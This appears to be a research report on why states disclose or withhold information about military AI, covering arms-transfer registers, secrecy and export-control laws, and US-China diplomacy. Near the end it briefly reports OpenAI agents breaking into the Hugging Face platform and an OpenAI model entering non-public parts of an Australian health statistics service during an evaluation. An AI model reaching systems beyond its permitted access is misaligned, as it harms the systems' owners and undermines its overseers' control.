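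Lack of capacity can't easily explain Singapore's choices. By mid-2010 it had never sent the UN a report on its military spending, despite its record of reporting to the arms register. It may have thought that breaking down its budget would reveal too much, or that the form wasn't worth the effort. Either way, it was choosing which subjects to report on, and an outsider who looked at only one of the two systems would have misjudged how open it was.

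Secrecy is easier to see in partial reports. China and Russia give the register only the number of items in each category. Russia reported sending 12 combat aircraft to Viet Nam in 2021 without naming the type, while Belarus reported delivering four MiG-29s to Serbia. A neighbour learns much more from the type of aircraft than from the number. Russia and China have reported this way for 30 years, so it is evidently a settled policy.

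War gives states another reason to withhold information. Several governments that promised Ukraine weapons in 2022, including France, Japan, Portugal and Spain, didn't officially specify what they were sending, and details could have helped Russia. Germany also withheld details at first but later published regular lists of what it had delivered. It was supporting the same army against the same enemy as the others, so the military risk left governments some choice about what to disclose.

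The Arms Trade Treaty provides the best figures on confidentiality, because its members can restrict a report so that only other members may read it. The treaty article quoted by the Stimson Center (2025) also lets them leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. Members restricted 8% of the reports covering 2015, 35% of those covering 2020 and 30% of those covering 2025. The number of public reports stayed between about 50 and 60 a year while the number of restricted ones rose from about four to more than 20, so restricted reports account for nearly all the growth in reporting under the treaty.

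A state may restrict a report without meaning to hide anything from its rivals. Of the 69 states that had reported on 2022 when Wezeman and colleagues checked, 19 had restricted their reports, and several of those 19 had also reported to the UN register, which publishes everything. They may have wanted to protect their figures on small arms, which are mandatory under the treaty but voluntary for the register. Rivals that belong to the treaty can also still read a restricted report, though journalists and campaigners can't.

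A government may want secrecy to avoid embarrassment, even if the facts would give no rival a military advantage. In 2008 pirates seized a ship carrying military equipment from Ukraine to Kenya, shortly after Ukraine had told the register that it had delivered tanks, artillery and small arms there. Investigators concluded that at least some of the weapons sent to Kenya had gone on to South Sudan, and Ukraine's report helped start a public debate about Kenya's role in the transfers.

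### Missing statistics and closed governments

Political scientists have studied missing data more systematically in economics. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland's *Democracy and Transparency* (2011) examined which policy-relevant statistics were missing from the World Bank's World Development Indicators, a database that relies heavily on what governments report. Democracies supplied more of these statistics than autocracies. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for income per head, participation in IMF programmes, fixed differences between countries and changes over time.

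Their later paper, *Measuring Transparency* (2014), used the gaps to build an index of government openness for 125 countries from 1980 to 2010. The model behind the index estimates how hard each statistic is to report and how inclined each government is to report. A government gets little credit for reporting a figure that nearly all governments supply, and more for one that most leave out.

Income per head is a rough measure of capacity, so the 2011 result suggests that politics affects reporting even among countries with similar resources. This is evidence of secrecy, but not of strategic secrecy, because an autocrat who hides unemployment figures is probably worried about citizens at home, and the figures would not help a foreign army. The World Bank also leaves out some figures because it doubts their quality, so not every gap is the government's choice.

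The method would suit military AI if enough states answered the same set of questions. A government that reports little on any subject would score low on all of them. One that reports reliably on budgets, arms transfers and cyber security but not on AI would stand out, and a general lack of staff would be a poor explanation for the omission.

### What happened when the rules changed

Changes to the reporting rules are better evidence of why states don't report than the reasons states give. If more states report after being offered help, that suggests they lacked capacity, while a rise after reports can be kept confidential suggests they wanted secrecy. But the UN and the treaty's members often changed several things at once, which makes the effects hard to separate.

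The clearest example is a box on the Arms Trade Treaty's reporting form. Since the reports covering 2021, states have been able to tick it to let UNODA use the same figures for the UN register. In the first year, 18 states ticked it in their public reports, but 11 of them seemed to be in the register already, so the box would add only seven reports. States gave this permission in 41 of the 70 reports on 2025. In late August 2026, the register had 72 reports on the previous year, compared with 40 at the same point in 2022.

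The two totals aren't fully comparable, because UNODA hadn't yet processed the ticked forms in August 2022. Some states that tick the box might also have reported separately even without the box. But the states that the box added to the register had already collected their figures and were willing to let the UN publish them. They had stayed out of the register only because joining it meant filling in another form. Neither secrecy nor a lack of data can explain that, so either they expected little benefit from reporting or they had so few staff that copying out a finished report was too much work.

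A shorter form helped less. The General Assembly adopted a simplified spending report in 2002, after regional workshops where officials discussed it. Spending reports rose from an average of 32 a year in the 1990s to 61 in 2001 and 80 in 2002, so much of the increase came before the short form existed. The workshops and other efforts to promote the system may explain more of it. On average, only 12% of reports, about nine a year, used the short form alone. African states sent no more than six spending reports in any year of that decade. This makes sense if their accounts were the problem, because a shorter form doesn't help a ministry that doesn't know what it spends.

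The 2016 group tried to make nil returns easier by recommending that a state with no plans to buy major weapons be allowed to send one nil return valid for up to three years. If annual paperwork had been the main obstacle, nil returns should have recovered. Their share of reports fell from 26% in 2015 to 10% for 2020, so the idea evidently didn't bring many states back. Some states may never have heard of it, and others may have cared too little about the register to send even one form every three years.

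The evidence on training and assistance gives more support to the capacity explanation. A state that joins the Arms Trade Treaty often has no system yet for recording arms transfers. As of March 2026, the reporting rate for 2024 was 68% overall and 83% among the 61 states that had been due to report since the first year, according to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026). These figures imply that only about half of the newer members had reported. Experience may not explain the whole gap, because the states that joined first may also have been keener from the start.

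SIPRI helped Cameroon examine its reporting, and the project produced a manual of procedures that new officials can follow. The manual addresses staff turnover, but we can't tell from one country how much such help achieves elsewhere.

However, few states seem to be asking for help. The treaty's secretariat was preparing support for five requests in its database of members' needs, and not all of these concerned reporting. By late August 2026, 45 of the 115 members due to report on 2025 hadn't done so. They may not have known that help was available. Members have also left other tools unused, which officials who answered a survey mostly attributed to a lack of awareness. But a government that really wanted to report and couldn't would presumably ask for help. UNIDIR also questions whether technical help alone will be enough.

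The effect of confidentiality is harder to judge because the treaty's members could restrict their reports from the beginning. The increase in restricted reports may have come from states that would otherwise have sent nothing, or from states that would have reported anyway and chose the more private option. The overall reporting rate fell during the same years, from 87% for 2015 to 69% for 2024, so confidentiality may have helped, but it did not keep most reluctant members reporting.

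Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have had to exchange annual declarations since 1987 on subjects such as high-security laboratories, research on defence against biological weapons, and unusual outbreaks of disease. For most of that time, fewer than half of the members sent a declaration in any given year. For many years only other members could normally read the declarations, but states can now choose to publish theirs or keep access restricted.

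Keeping declarations from the public was therefore not enough to make most states report. Strategic secrecy could still explain why they don't, because a member's rivals usually belong to the convention too and can read its restricted declaration. A test of that explanation would keep a state's declaration from its rivals, for example by letting it report only to allies or to a trusted office that published only totals. None of these systems has tried that on a large scale.

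### What carries over to military AI

The arms register depends on things that people can count. A battle tank, for example, must weigh at least 16.5 tonnes and carry a high-velocity gun with a calibre of at least 75 millimetres. Even with definitions this specific, officials disagree about what to include. Military AI has no agreed units. One model may run on thousands of drones, or an army may use 20 versions of it in a year, and nobody has settled whether to count that as one system, 20 or thousands. The register already covers armed drones, but a state can report ten of them without saying whether a person or a program chooses their targets.

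This difference gives states more room to avoid answering. A ministry that leaves 12 fighter jets out of a report has clearly omitted something, but one that leaves out a targeting program can say it didn't think the program counted as AI. The difference also makes honest reporting harder, because officials have to agree on definitions before they can collect figures.

Secrecy is also likely to be a stronger motive for not reporting on AI than it was for arms. Much of the evidence against that motive in arms reporting is that states withheld information that was public anyway, because exporters report their sales, newspapers photograph new tanks, and finance ministries publish budgets. Military AI is much harder to observe from outside, so withholding information about it does more to keep it secret.

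The findings about effort apply more easily to AI. The arms reporting systems lost most of their reports from states with nothing to declare, and many states asked about military AI probably have very little of it. The UN register of military AI that Pakistan suggested would face the same problem. If it offered these states nothing in return, they would probably stop reporting after a few years, however many took part at the start. Letting states submit one report to several forums would probably help, as the box on the treaty form did.

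Cyber security is a closer comparison, because cyber weapons are also software and nobody can count them either. In the UNIDIR study *From Cyberspace to AI*, Lopez Conte (2026) looks to cyber security for lessons on cooperation, accountability and confidence-building in military AI. States in regional organisations, which often include neighbours on bad terms, have mostly avoided the counting problem by exchanging information that doesn't require counting weapons. According to interface's *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, they keep directories of contacts in each other's governments, share their cyber security strategies, and exchange views on threats and on how international law applies.

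States are slow to publish even harmless information. By October 2026, only 37 states, or 19% of UN members, had published a position on how international law applies in cyberspace, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026). That is close to the 16% that answered the UN's call on military AI in time, even though UN negotiations on cyber security had begun more than 20 years earlier. A legal position reveals no software flaws or targets, but it takes lawyers to write and can limit what a government may later do or complain about. Lack of capacity and caution about future commitments are therefore both better explanations than fear of exposing capabilities.

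The UN talks have not removed these obstacles. They ended in July 2025 with a final report that contained little new, according to Wired-Gov's *UN Norms* (2026), and states have replaced them with a permanent forum.

In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto argues that states inside and outside the OSCE should instead draw on an older exchange to design confidence-building measures for military AI. Under the Vienna Document, OSCE members send each other information about their armed forces every year and admit inspectors to check it. They already have officials who prepare these exchanges, so adding a few questions about AI policies and test procedures would take less work than starting a new system. States outside the OSCE would first have to set up offices to prepare the information. Because Russia and Ukraine are both members, the OSCE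 states would also learn how much governments will disclose about their AI when an enemy is certain to read it.

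## When the law forbids sharing, and when it serves as a reason not to

Nearly every state punishes officials who release defence secrets, so almost any government could cite a law when it declines to describe its military AI. Whether the law is the real reason depends mainly on who could lift the restriction. A diplomat who could go to prison for answering a question is legally barred from answering it, but the diplomat's government may be free to declassify the answer. If the government withholds it because a rival would benefit, its reason is strategic secrecy, which it uses the law to enforce.

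Some international texts also let states leave security matters out of what they report. A government that uses one of these exemptions could legally have shared the information, so the exemption doesn't explain why it didn't.

### American classification rules

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets out rules for classifying information across the US government. An authorised official may classify information only if its unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security that the official can identify or describe. The information must also fall under one of eight headings, including weapons systems, intelligence activities, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems that matter to national security. Test failures in a targeting model would almost certainly qualify. A general policy on military AI would be harder to classify, because few officials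 could describe the damage its release would do.

The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide inefficiency or error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. If they have significant doubt about whether information needs to be classified, they must not classify it. They must also mark the classified parts of a document and, where practicable, move a small classified portion into a separate annex. An American official drafting a reply to the UN can therefore remove the classified paragraphs and send the rest, so these rules explain why a state would reply in part much better than why it would not reply at all.

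One provision could justify a wider refusal because it lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal something they don't reveal separately. If the UN asked for a list of every AI system the armed forces use, officials might be able to classify the list even if the government had already announced each system.

Officials must also set an end date for classification, usually no more than ten years away, or up to 25 years for more sensitive material, and they must declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standard. If a report on a software fault stays secret after the army has fixed every system with the fault, perhaps nobody has had time to review it, which is a lack of capacity, or somebody wants it kept secret for another reason.

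Presidents can change most of these rules. Executive orders on classification cite the president's constitutional authority, and courts have been wary of second-guessing the executive on national security, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). An American diplomat may therefore be legally barred from answering a question that the US government as a whole is free to answer. The rules still allow a fairly detailed answer, as the US demonstrated when it named missiles and cited published policies in its reply to the UN.

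### China's state secrets and "work secrets"

China's revised Law on Guarding State Secrets, which took effect on 1 May 2024, kept the earlier law's broad definition of a state secret, according to the law firm WilmerHale's client note *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024). The Chinese text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests, that officials have designated by a legal procedure, and that is restricted to a limited group for a limited time. "National interests" could cover much more than the damage an American official has to describe when classifying information.

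The revision also added a category called work secrets. Government bodies must now protect information that is not a state secret but "will cause certain adverse effects if leaked", according to Al Jazeera's *China broadens law on state secrets to include ‘work secrets’*, which quotes the Xinhua news agency. Xinhua said separate rules on managing work secrets would follow.

This category could affect less sensitive information. A draft policy on military AI or a description of how the army tests drones might not be a state secret, but releasing it could still cause some "adverse effect", even one as minor as an awkward question from another government. An official who isn't sure will probably ask for permission or say nothing. Outsiders would see the resulting delay as slow clearance, which officials elsewhere attribute to limited capacity.

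China's state secrets law didn't stop it from answering the UN on time in April 2025, almost a year after the law's revision took effect. The law stops officials from releasing secrets without approval, but the leadership can approve any release. An official from the State Secrets Bureau told Xinhua that the revision had written the Communist Party's management of secrecy into law, so the people who could approve a fuller reply also control the system that decides what is secret. The law therefore mostly doesn't prevent the government from sharing information, even though it may prevent an individual official from doing so.

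### European rules that leave security out

Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. It also lets members take measures they consider necessary to protect those interests in the production and trade of arms. It does not forbid governments to disclose anything. The article releases members only from duties under EU law, and the UN's call for views was voluntary, so it created no duty to respond.

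A member that invokes the article must prove it needs the exemption. The EU's Court of Justice held this in 2009, when it ruled against Finland, Germany and several other members that had imported military equipment without paying the EU the customs duties on it. Some had argued that the customs paperwork would expose military information, but the court found that officials handling sensitive data had to keep it confidential and that the declarations weren't detailed enough to do harm. The UN has no court that could examine a government's reasons for leaving something out of a reply.

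The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its duties to test high-risk systems and document them for regulators therefore don't cover a purely military targeting tool, although they can apply if a police force later uses the same tool. The exclusion doesn't ban disclosure, but it may leave governments with less to disclose about such tools.

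The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that join must report on how they carry it out and exchange information about AI's effects on human rights and democracy. The convention doesn't cover national defence. States also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. A government could still report on its military's use of AI, but if none does, we can't infer much from that.

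All three texts let the state decide what to disclose, as does the REAIM clause on national security. Article 346 also applies equally to all 27 EU members, so it can't explain why only some of them sent the UN their own replies.

### Secrets that belong to an ally or a company

A government can't always release what it knows, even if it wants to. Intelligence services usually share information on condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on without their consent. If Britain told Japan that a certain jamming signal confuses a rival's drones, Japan would need British permission to tell anyone else. The American order protects such material more strongly than most other material. Officials presume that its unauthorised release damages national security, and they must protect it at least as strictly as the government that supplied it does.

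Courts take these conditions seriously but don't always enforce them. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal considered whether to publish seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence about the mistreatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The British foreign secretary argued that publishing them without American consent would endanger future cooperation. The court agreed that the principle of getting consent was important but ordered publication, largely because an American court had already made findings about the mistreatment public.

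An ally's conditions on sharing can cover more than intelligence reports. If an army trained a target-recognition model partly on an ally's satellite images, the model's accuracy figures could reveal what those images contain. But these conditions would not normally stop a state from describing its own policy or saying which office reviews new weapons. A state that is really bound by them should omit the same items everywhere and answer the rest. It can also ask the ally for permission, which takes little effort. If it has never asked, the ally's conditions are probably not the main obstacle to sharing.

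Contracts and trade-secret law protect information that belongs to companies. In the United States, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. Suppliers' governments can add their own restrictions. For example, a state that buys an American weapon generally needs US approval before it shares controlled technical data about the weapon with another country. These rules could matter a great deal to the many states that expect to buy their military AI abroad.

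A government has more control over a confidentiality clause in a supplier's contract than over an ally's secret, because it agreed to the clause. Before signing, a large buyer could insist on the right to publish a summary of the test results, but a small country buying ten drones may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

If the supplier kept the test data, or later updated the model without saying exactly what changed, the government doesn't have the facts. It then lacks the capacity to share them, and the supplier's permission to publish wouldn't help unless the supplier also handed over the results.

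Suppose an army uses ten AI systems, four that it built and six that it bought. Contracts forbid it to discuss the test results of four of the purchased systems, and it never received results for the other two. If the government reports no test results at all, the contracts explain four of the gaps and missing data explains two. The government still needs another reason for not reporting results for the four systems the army built.

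### China's draft export controls

Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so a government could cite them as a reason not to discuss its AI. On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of banned or restricted exports (商务部, 2026). The additions cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November.

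The catalogue already had two parts, according to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The first part lists technologies that nobody may export under any circumstances. The second, which is much longer, lists technologies that companies may export subject to restrictions.

The draft bans exports of large models trained on the country's most sensitive data and of agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026). *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, gives the technical thresholds. A large model's core technology is restricted if the model took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters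 (the numbers it learns in training), or ranks among the world's ten most capable. An agent's planning technology is restricted if it can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps with a set level of accuracy.

The controls also depend on what a technology is for. A sufficiently capable agent is normally restricted, but it moves to the banned list if it is specifically or mainly for defence, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an explainer from the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天. The controls would therefore be strictest for the military systems that other governments most want to know about.

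They would still rarely affect what governments tell each other. The commerce ministry's main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to the Xinhua report *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026). Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license its use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. A diplomat who tells the UN how the Chinese army tests its drones does none of these things, though the ministry can add other cases.

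Handing over the technology itself, however, could count as an export even in a joint project between two governments, because China's regulations on technology trade also cover transfers through economic and technical cooperation. Neither the announcement nor the ministry's published answers contain a general exemption for governments. The table shows how the controls would probably apply if China adopted the draft unchanged.

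| What China might share with another government | Would the draft controls apply? |
|---|---|
| A policy, or a reply to a UN questionnaire | No |
| A general description of test procedures | Almost certainly not |
| A report on a system's failure | Probably not, unless it explained how to build a controlled technology |
| Access to a restricted model that stays on servers in China | No |
| A copy of a restricted, unpublished model to run abroad | Yes; the exporter would need a licence |
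| A high-performance agent built for defence | Yes; China would ban the export |

The controls exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. 荣 gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks among the world's top ten models but whose weights anyone can download. China couldn't convincingly cite the controls as a reason not to discuss that model, though it could still keep quiet about how its army uses the model.

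China's reasons for the draft also seem to have little to do with requests from the UN. 荣 connects the draft with Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to a takeover by Meta. Chinese authorities blocked the deal in April 2026. The commerce ministry says it aims to keep dangerous technology from spreading or getting out of control, and the technologies it wants to ban include AI that writes and alters malicious code. Both concerns involve transfers of technology, which answering a questionnaire about policy doesn't require.

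The ministry also offers easier treatment to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. Members would get more support for exports needed for training, technology sharing or joint work on rules. China can therefore relax the restrictions for governments it wants to work with. If it later gave a restricted model to one government and cited the law when refusing another, the law alone wouldn't explain the difference.

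### How to tell a legal bar from a pretext

A government that publishes a fact at home can't plausibly say that secrecy law forbids it to send the same fact to the UN. South Africa, for instance, publishes its defence budgets, so a secrecy law is an unlikely reason for its missing spending reports. Parliamentary papers, budgets and ministry websites are better evidence of official publication than newspaper reports, which may rest on leaks. Under the American order, a leak doesn't automatically declassify anything, so an official may still be forbidden to confirm what the press has reported.

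A government that waives a legal restriction for its allies has some power to lift it. American classified documents, for example, can carry a marking that names the foreign governments allowed to receive them, so US law permits some sharing of these documents and officials choose the recipients. If a government gives test results to its allies and withholds them from everyone else, it is more likely to be acting out of strategic secrecy than because the law forbids sharing. However, a treaty or contract may limit the results to those allies, and the government would then need the other parties' consent to share them more widely. If even close allies can't get the results, there may be none to share, or a supplier's contract may prevent the government from sharing them.

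If the law stops states from sharing information, states with similar laws should give similar answers to requests for it. France, Britain and the Netherlands all punish officials who reveal defence secrets, but only France named AI systems in use in its reply to the UN. Laws that look alike can still differ in their details, so following a single state over time is also useful. Germany, for example, switched to publishing lists of the weapons it sent to Ukraine, which shows that its government either could have released the information all along or had removed whatever prevented it.

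| What an outsider observes | More likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The ministry has already published the same facts at home | Another reason, such as low expected benefit or diplomatic objection |
| Allies receive the facts and rivals don't | Strategic secrecy, unless an agreement limits who may receive them |
| The state omits only one supplier's data, in every forum | A contract or trade-secret law |
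| States with similar laws disclose the same kind of fact | A choice by the government, or a lack of capacity |
| Nobody receives anything, at home or abroad | Unclear |

The last row is the hardest to interpret. A very closed state may publish nothing at home, grant no waivers and have a sweeping secrecy law. The law then bars its officials from sharing, but its leaders wrote the law and could change it. They may have written it to keep rivals uncertain or to hide waste and failure from their own citizens, and outsiders can't tell which from its text.

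When a state leaves a question on a questionnaire blank, international bodies could learn more by asking it to name the law or type of agreement that prevents an answer, and to say who can waive it. The reply would rarely reveal anything about a weapon. A government that faces a real legal bar should usually be able to identify it, and the UN or another government could then ask the right ally, company or ministry for consent.

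## What the United States and China share in one setting and refuse in another

Whether the United States and China join international work on military AI depends a good deal on who runs it, but what they say about their own systems varies much less between settings.

A state's staff, expertise and most of its laws stay roughly the same from one setting to another, so if it accepts a request in one and refuses a similar request in another, the reason is probably not a lack of capacity or a legal bar. Strategic secrecy should explain the refusal only if the two requests differ in what the state would reveal or who would find out. If they don't, the state probably objects on diplomatic grounds or expects more in return from one partner than from the other.

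A new government, though, may bring in officials with different views about secrecy. The United States and China are also unusual in having many AI experts and diplomats and a great deal to hide, so their conduct can't explain why a country with only two disarmament officials misses a deadline.

| Date | Setting | What it asked of states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM summit, The Hague | Support for a general call to action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
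| September 2024 | REAIM summit, Seoul | Exchange of good practices and lessons | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| April 2025 | UN call for views | A written statement | Replied late | Replied on time |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on military AI | Three days of informal talks | Voted against | Neither voted against nor abstained |
| February 2026 | REAIM summit, A Coruña | Policies, oversight arrangements and review methods | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
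| September 2026 | US-China summit, Washington | Exchange of views, notice of incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| By October 2026 | UNIDIR's AI centre | Money | Contributed | Contributed |

### Changes of position at the REAIM summits

The United States endorsed the 2024 text under Joe Biden and declined the 2026 one a year after Donald Trump returned to office. The request for information had become more specific by 2026, but Trump's officials could have answered it with the published policies they had already cited to the UN, and the national security exemption would have let them withhold the rest. Answering would have exposed almost nothing new, so secrecy is a poor explanation for the switch.

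American officials' public objections were about who should govern AI. At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, the United States argued that the UN was the wrong venue and that countries should keep control of their own AI policies. It preferred to work with like-minded nations, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. These objections explain American votes at the UN better than they explain the decision in A Coruña. REAIM has no power over anyone, and it was started by two American allies, the Netherlands and South Korea. A government that prefers like-minded partners should have found it one of the more attractive forums.

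Two diplomatic explanations remain. Delegates in A Coruña blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, and the host was a European government. The administration may also have disliked some of the declaration's 20 principles, which, according to Dawn, included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Critics can quote even a voluntary principle. Neither explanation has much to do with information, but a new government changes many things at once, and nobody can rule out that this one also preferred more secrecy.

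China changed its position too. Press reports in 2023 listed it among the countries that joined the call to action in The Hague, but it did not endorse the Seoul text. Dawn's report on the 2026 summit says China endorsed neither, which conflicts with the 2023 reports about The Hague.

China had the same leader throughout, so a change of government can't explain why it stopped endorsing the summit declarations. The revised secrets law that took effect between the first two summits doesn't explain it either, because endorsing a declaration reveals no secrets. The Seoul text was more detailed than the one from The Hague, and one passage stressed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later, at a meeting in Peru, Xi Jinping agreed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China could evidently accept some version of that idea when dealing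 directly with the United States. It may have objected to other passages in the Seoul text, or to endorsing a text in a forum run largely by American allies.

In February 2026, neither the United States nor China endorsed the Spanish declaration. But in November, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he added that competition between the two countries would not affect this.

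The principle is close to the one in the Spanish text, but the comparison is loose. The declaration contained 19 other principles, and either government could have objected to any of them. An understanding between two leaders also commits them to less than a published text does, and Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement from the talks included this one. Still, these cases suggest that the two governments object less to some principles than to endorsing them in other people's declarations.

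### Votes, statements and money at the United Nations

The United States co-sponsored the 2024 resolution that asked for states' views on military AI. A year later it was one of five states to vote against the follow-up resolution, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Bruun and colleagues record 167 votes in favour and five abstentions. The new resolution arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, where states would discuss the UN Secretary-General's report on the replies. A delegation could attend without mentioning its own armed forces, so the talks put American secrets at no more risk than the call for views had.

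The American votes on autonomous weapons are even harder to explain by secrecy. In 2024, the United States supported a resolution that set up two days of consultations in New York. In 2025, it voted against a resolution that only encouraged further exchanges, which was a smaller request. Bruun and colleagues think the likely reasons include the change of administration, greater geopolitical tension and objections to the wording.

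The United States convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI and security in 2024. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, published by the Washington research centre CSIS, reports that in September 2025 the United States used a Council debate to oppose "any and all multilateral AI governance initiatives". Because the forum was the same both times, the new administration's politics must account for most of the change in the US position.

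The United States also objects to UN bodies that have nothing to do with armed forces. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance. Bruun and colleagues point out that both deal only with non-military uses. The Assembly adopted their terms without a vote, so we can't infer much from that decision about where either government stood. But a month later the United States came out against all such initiatives, civilian as well as military. A wish to protect military secrets can't explain its opposition to the civilian bodies, although officials may have worried about American companies. The panel later published an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

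China has been friendlier to UN talks than the United States has. It did not oppose or abstain on the 2025 resolution on military AI. At a Security Council meeting on advanced AI in September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation describes China's position at the meeting as the opposite of his.

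China is more cautious about limits on weapons, and it abstained on the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. In the long-running expert talks in Geneva, China and the United States were among a few states that insisted on discussing only "lethal" autonomous weapons, while most states wanted to drop the word. Bruun and colleagues attribute such disputes over definitions to states' interests in how many weapons an eventual agreement would cover. The two rivals took the same side because both own weapons that broader rules might cover, which gives them a reason to resist limits whether or not they have anything to hide.

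China's support for UN talks hasn't made it more forthcoming about its own forces. Neither China nor the United States described current capabilities or failures in its reply to the call for views, regardless of its attitude to the UN. The omissions could be due to secrecy, or to the call not requesting this information.

The June 2026 exchanges in Geneva could provide better evidence, because a vote on whether to hold a meeting doesn't show what a delegation says there. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the UN's recent discussions as adding a new forum on military AI. It remains unclear what either government contributed. If American officials attended talks they had voted against and described their test procedures, their objection was to the UN process, not to sharing that information. If China argued for the talks and then spoke only about principles,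 its support for the forum tells us little about its openness.

Both governments also give money to UN work on military AI. UNIDIR set up a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in the summer of 2026. Its director, Robin Geiss, said in October that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had helped fund it, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The United States and Russia had voted against the Geneva exchanges less than a year before.

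Diplomacy explains this contrast better than secrecy does, since a government can attend a meeting or pay for a research centre without disclosing anything. States might one day turn informal talks into negotiations, whereas a research institute can only publish and advise. But Geiss named the funders without saying how much each gave or when, so the American contribution could be small or the result of an earlier decision. Governments also fund research to influence it or to learn what others are doing, so a contribution shows little more than that a government isn't trying to stop all UN work on the subject.

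*US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports a related point Geiss had made in Beijing that summer. He thought a global convention was unrealistic for now, even though countries broadly agreed that international humanitarian law applies to AI weapons, that humans must control the use of force, and that AI should stay out of nuclear command. If Geiss is right, disagreement over these core principles isn't preventing a treaty. Secrecy could still be an obstacle later, because states can agree on a principle without letting anyone check whether they follow it.

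### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States made its offer to China in the same week that Kratsios spoke at the Security Council. On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent called for the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). Chinese state media said only that the two sides had discussed AI-related issues. The negotiators left chip export controls out, and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

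By 26 September both governments had published nearly identical summaries of what Trump and Xi had agreed, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The two countries would set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and a channel for AI incidents. The next exchange would take place "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports, but the Chinese summary still called it AI.

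US officials warned the Security Council about the direction of international dialogue on AI and, within days, agreed to a dialogue with China. This is the best comparison available for the United States, because its staff, laws and government were the same all week. The UN had also arranged an exchange of views, in Geneva, over American opposition. If fear of rivals had decided the matter, the United States should have been least willing to talk to China. Kratsios had objected to dialogue turning into governance, which two governments can easily prevent when they are the only participants.

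A two-way channel also gives each side information in return, so expected benefit may explain the difference as well as diplomacy does. China's AI incidents matter more to the United States than any other country's, and the reverse is also true. Most other states at a UN meeting have no comparable warnings to offer. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel who spoke at the same Beijing event as Geiss, argued that the two dominant AI powers should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe.

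Most of what is known about what the channel would cover comes from Bessent. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said the dialogue would let each side share how it tests advanced models before release, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents involving either country's models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary didn't list these subjects. Neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning.

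China's vagueness may reflect secrecy, but there are simpler explanations. Bessent described what the American side expected to discuss, and China may not have agreed to all of it. The Trump administration was also presenting the talks as an achievement, which gave it a political reason to share details.

A warning might describe an incident like one from June 2026, when one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia's prime minister disclosed the incident on 23 September, the day of the Security Council meeting.

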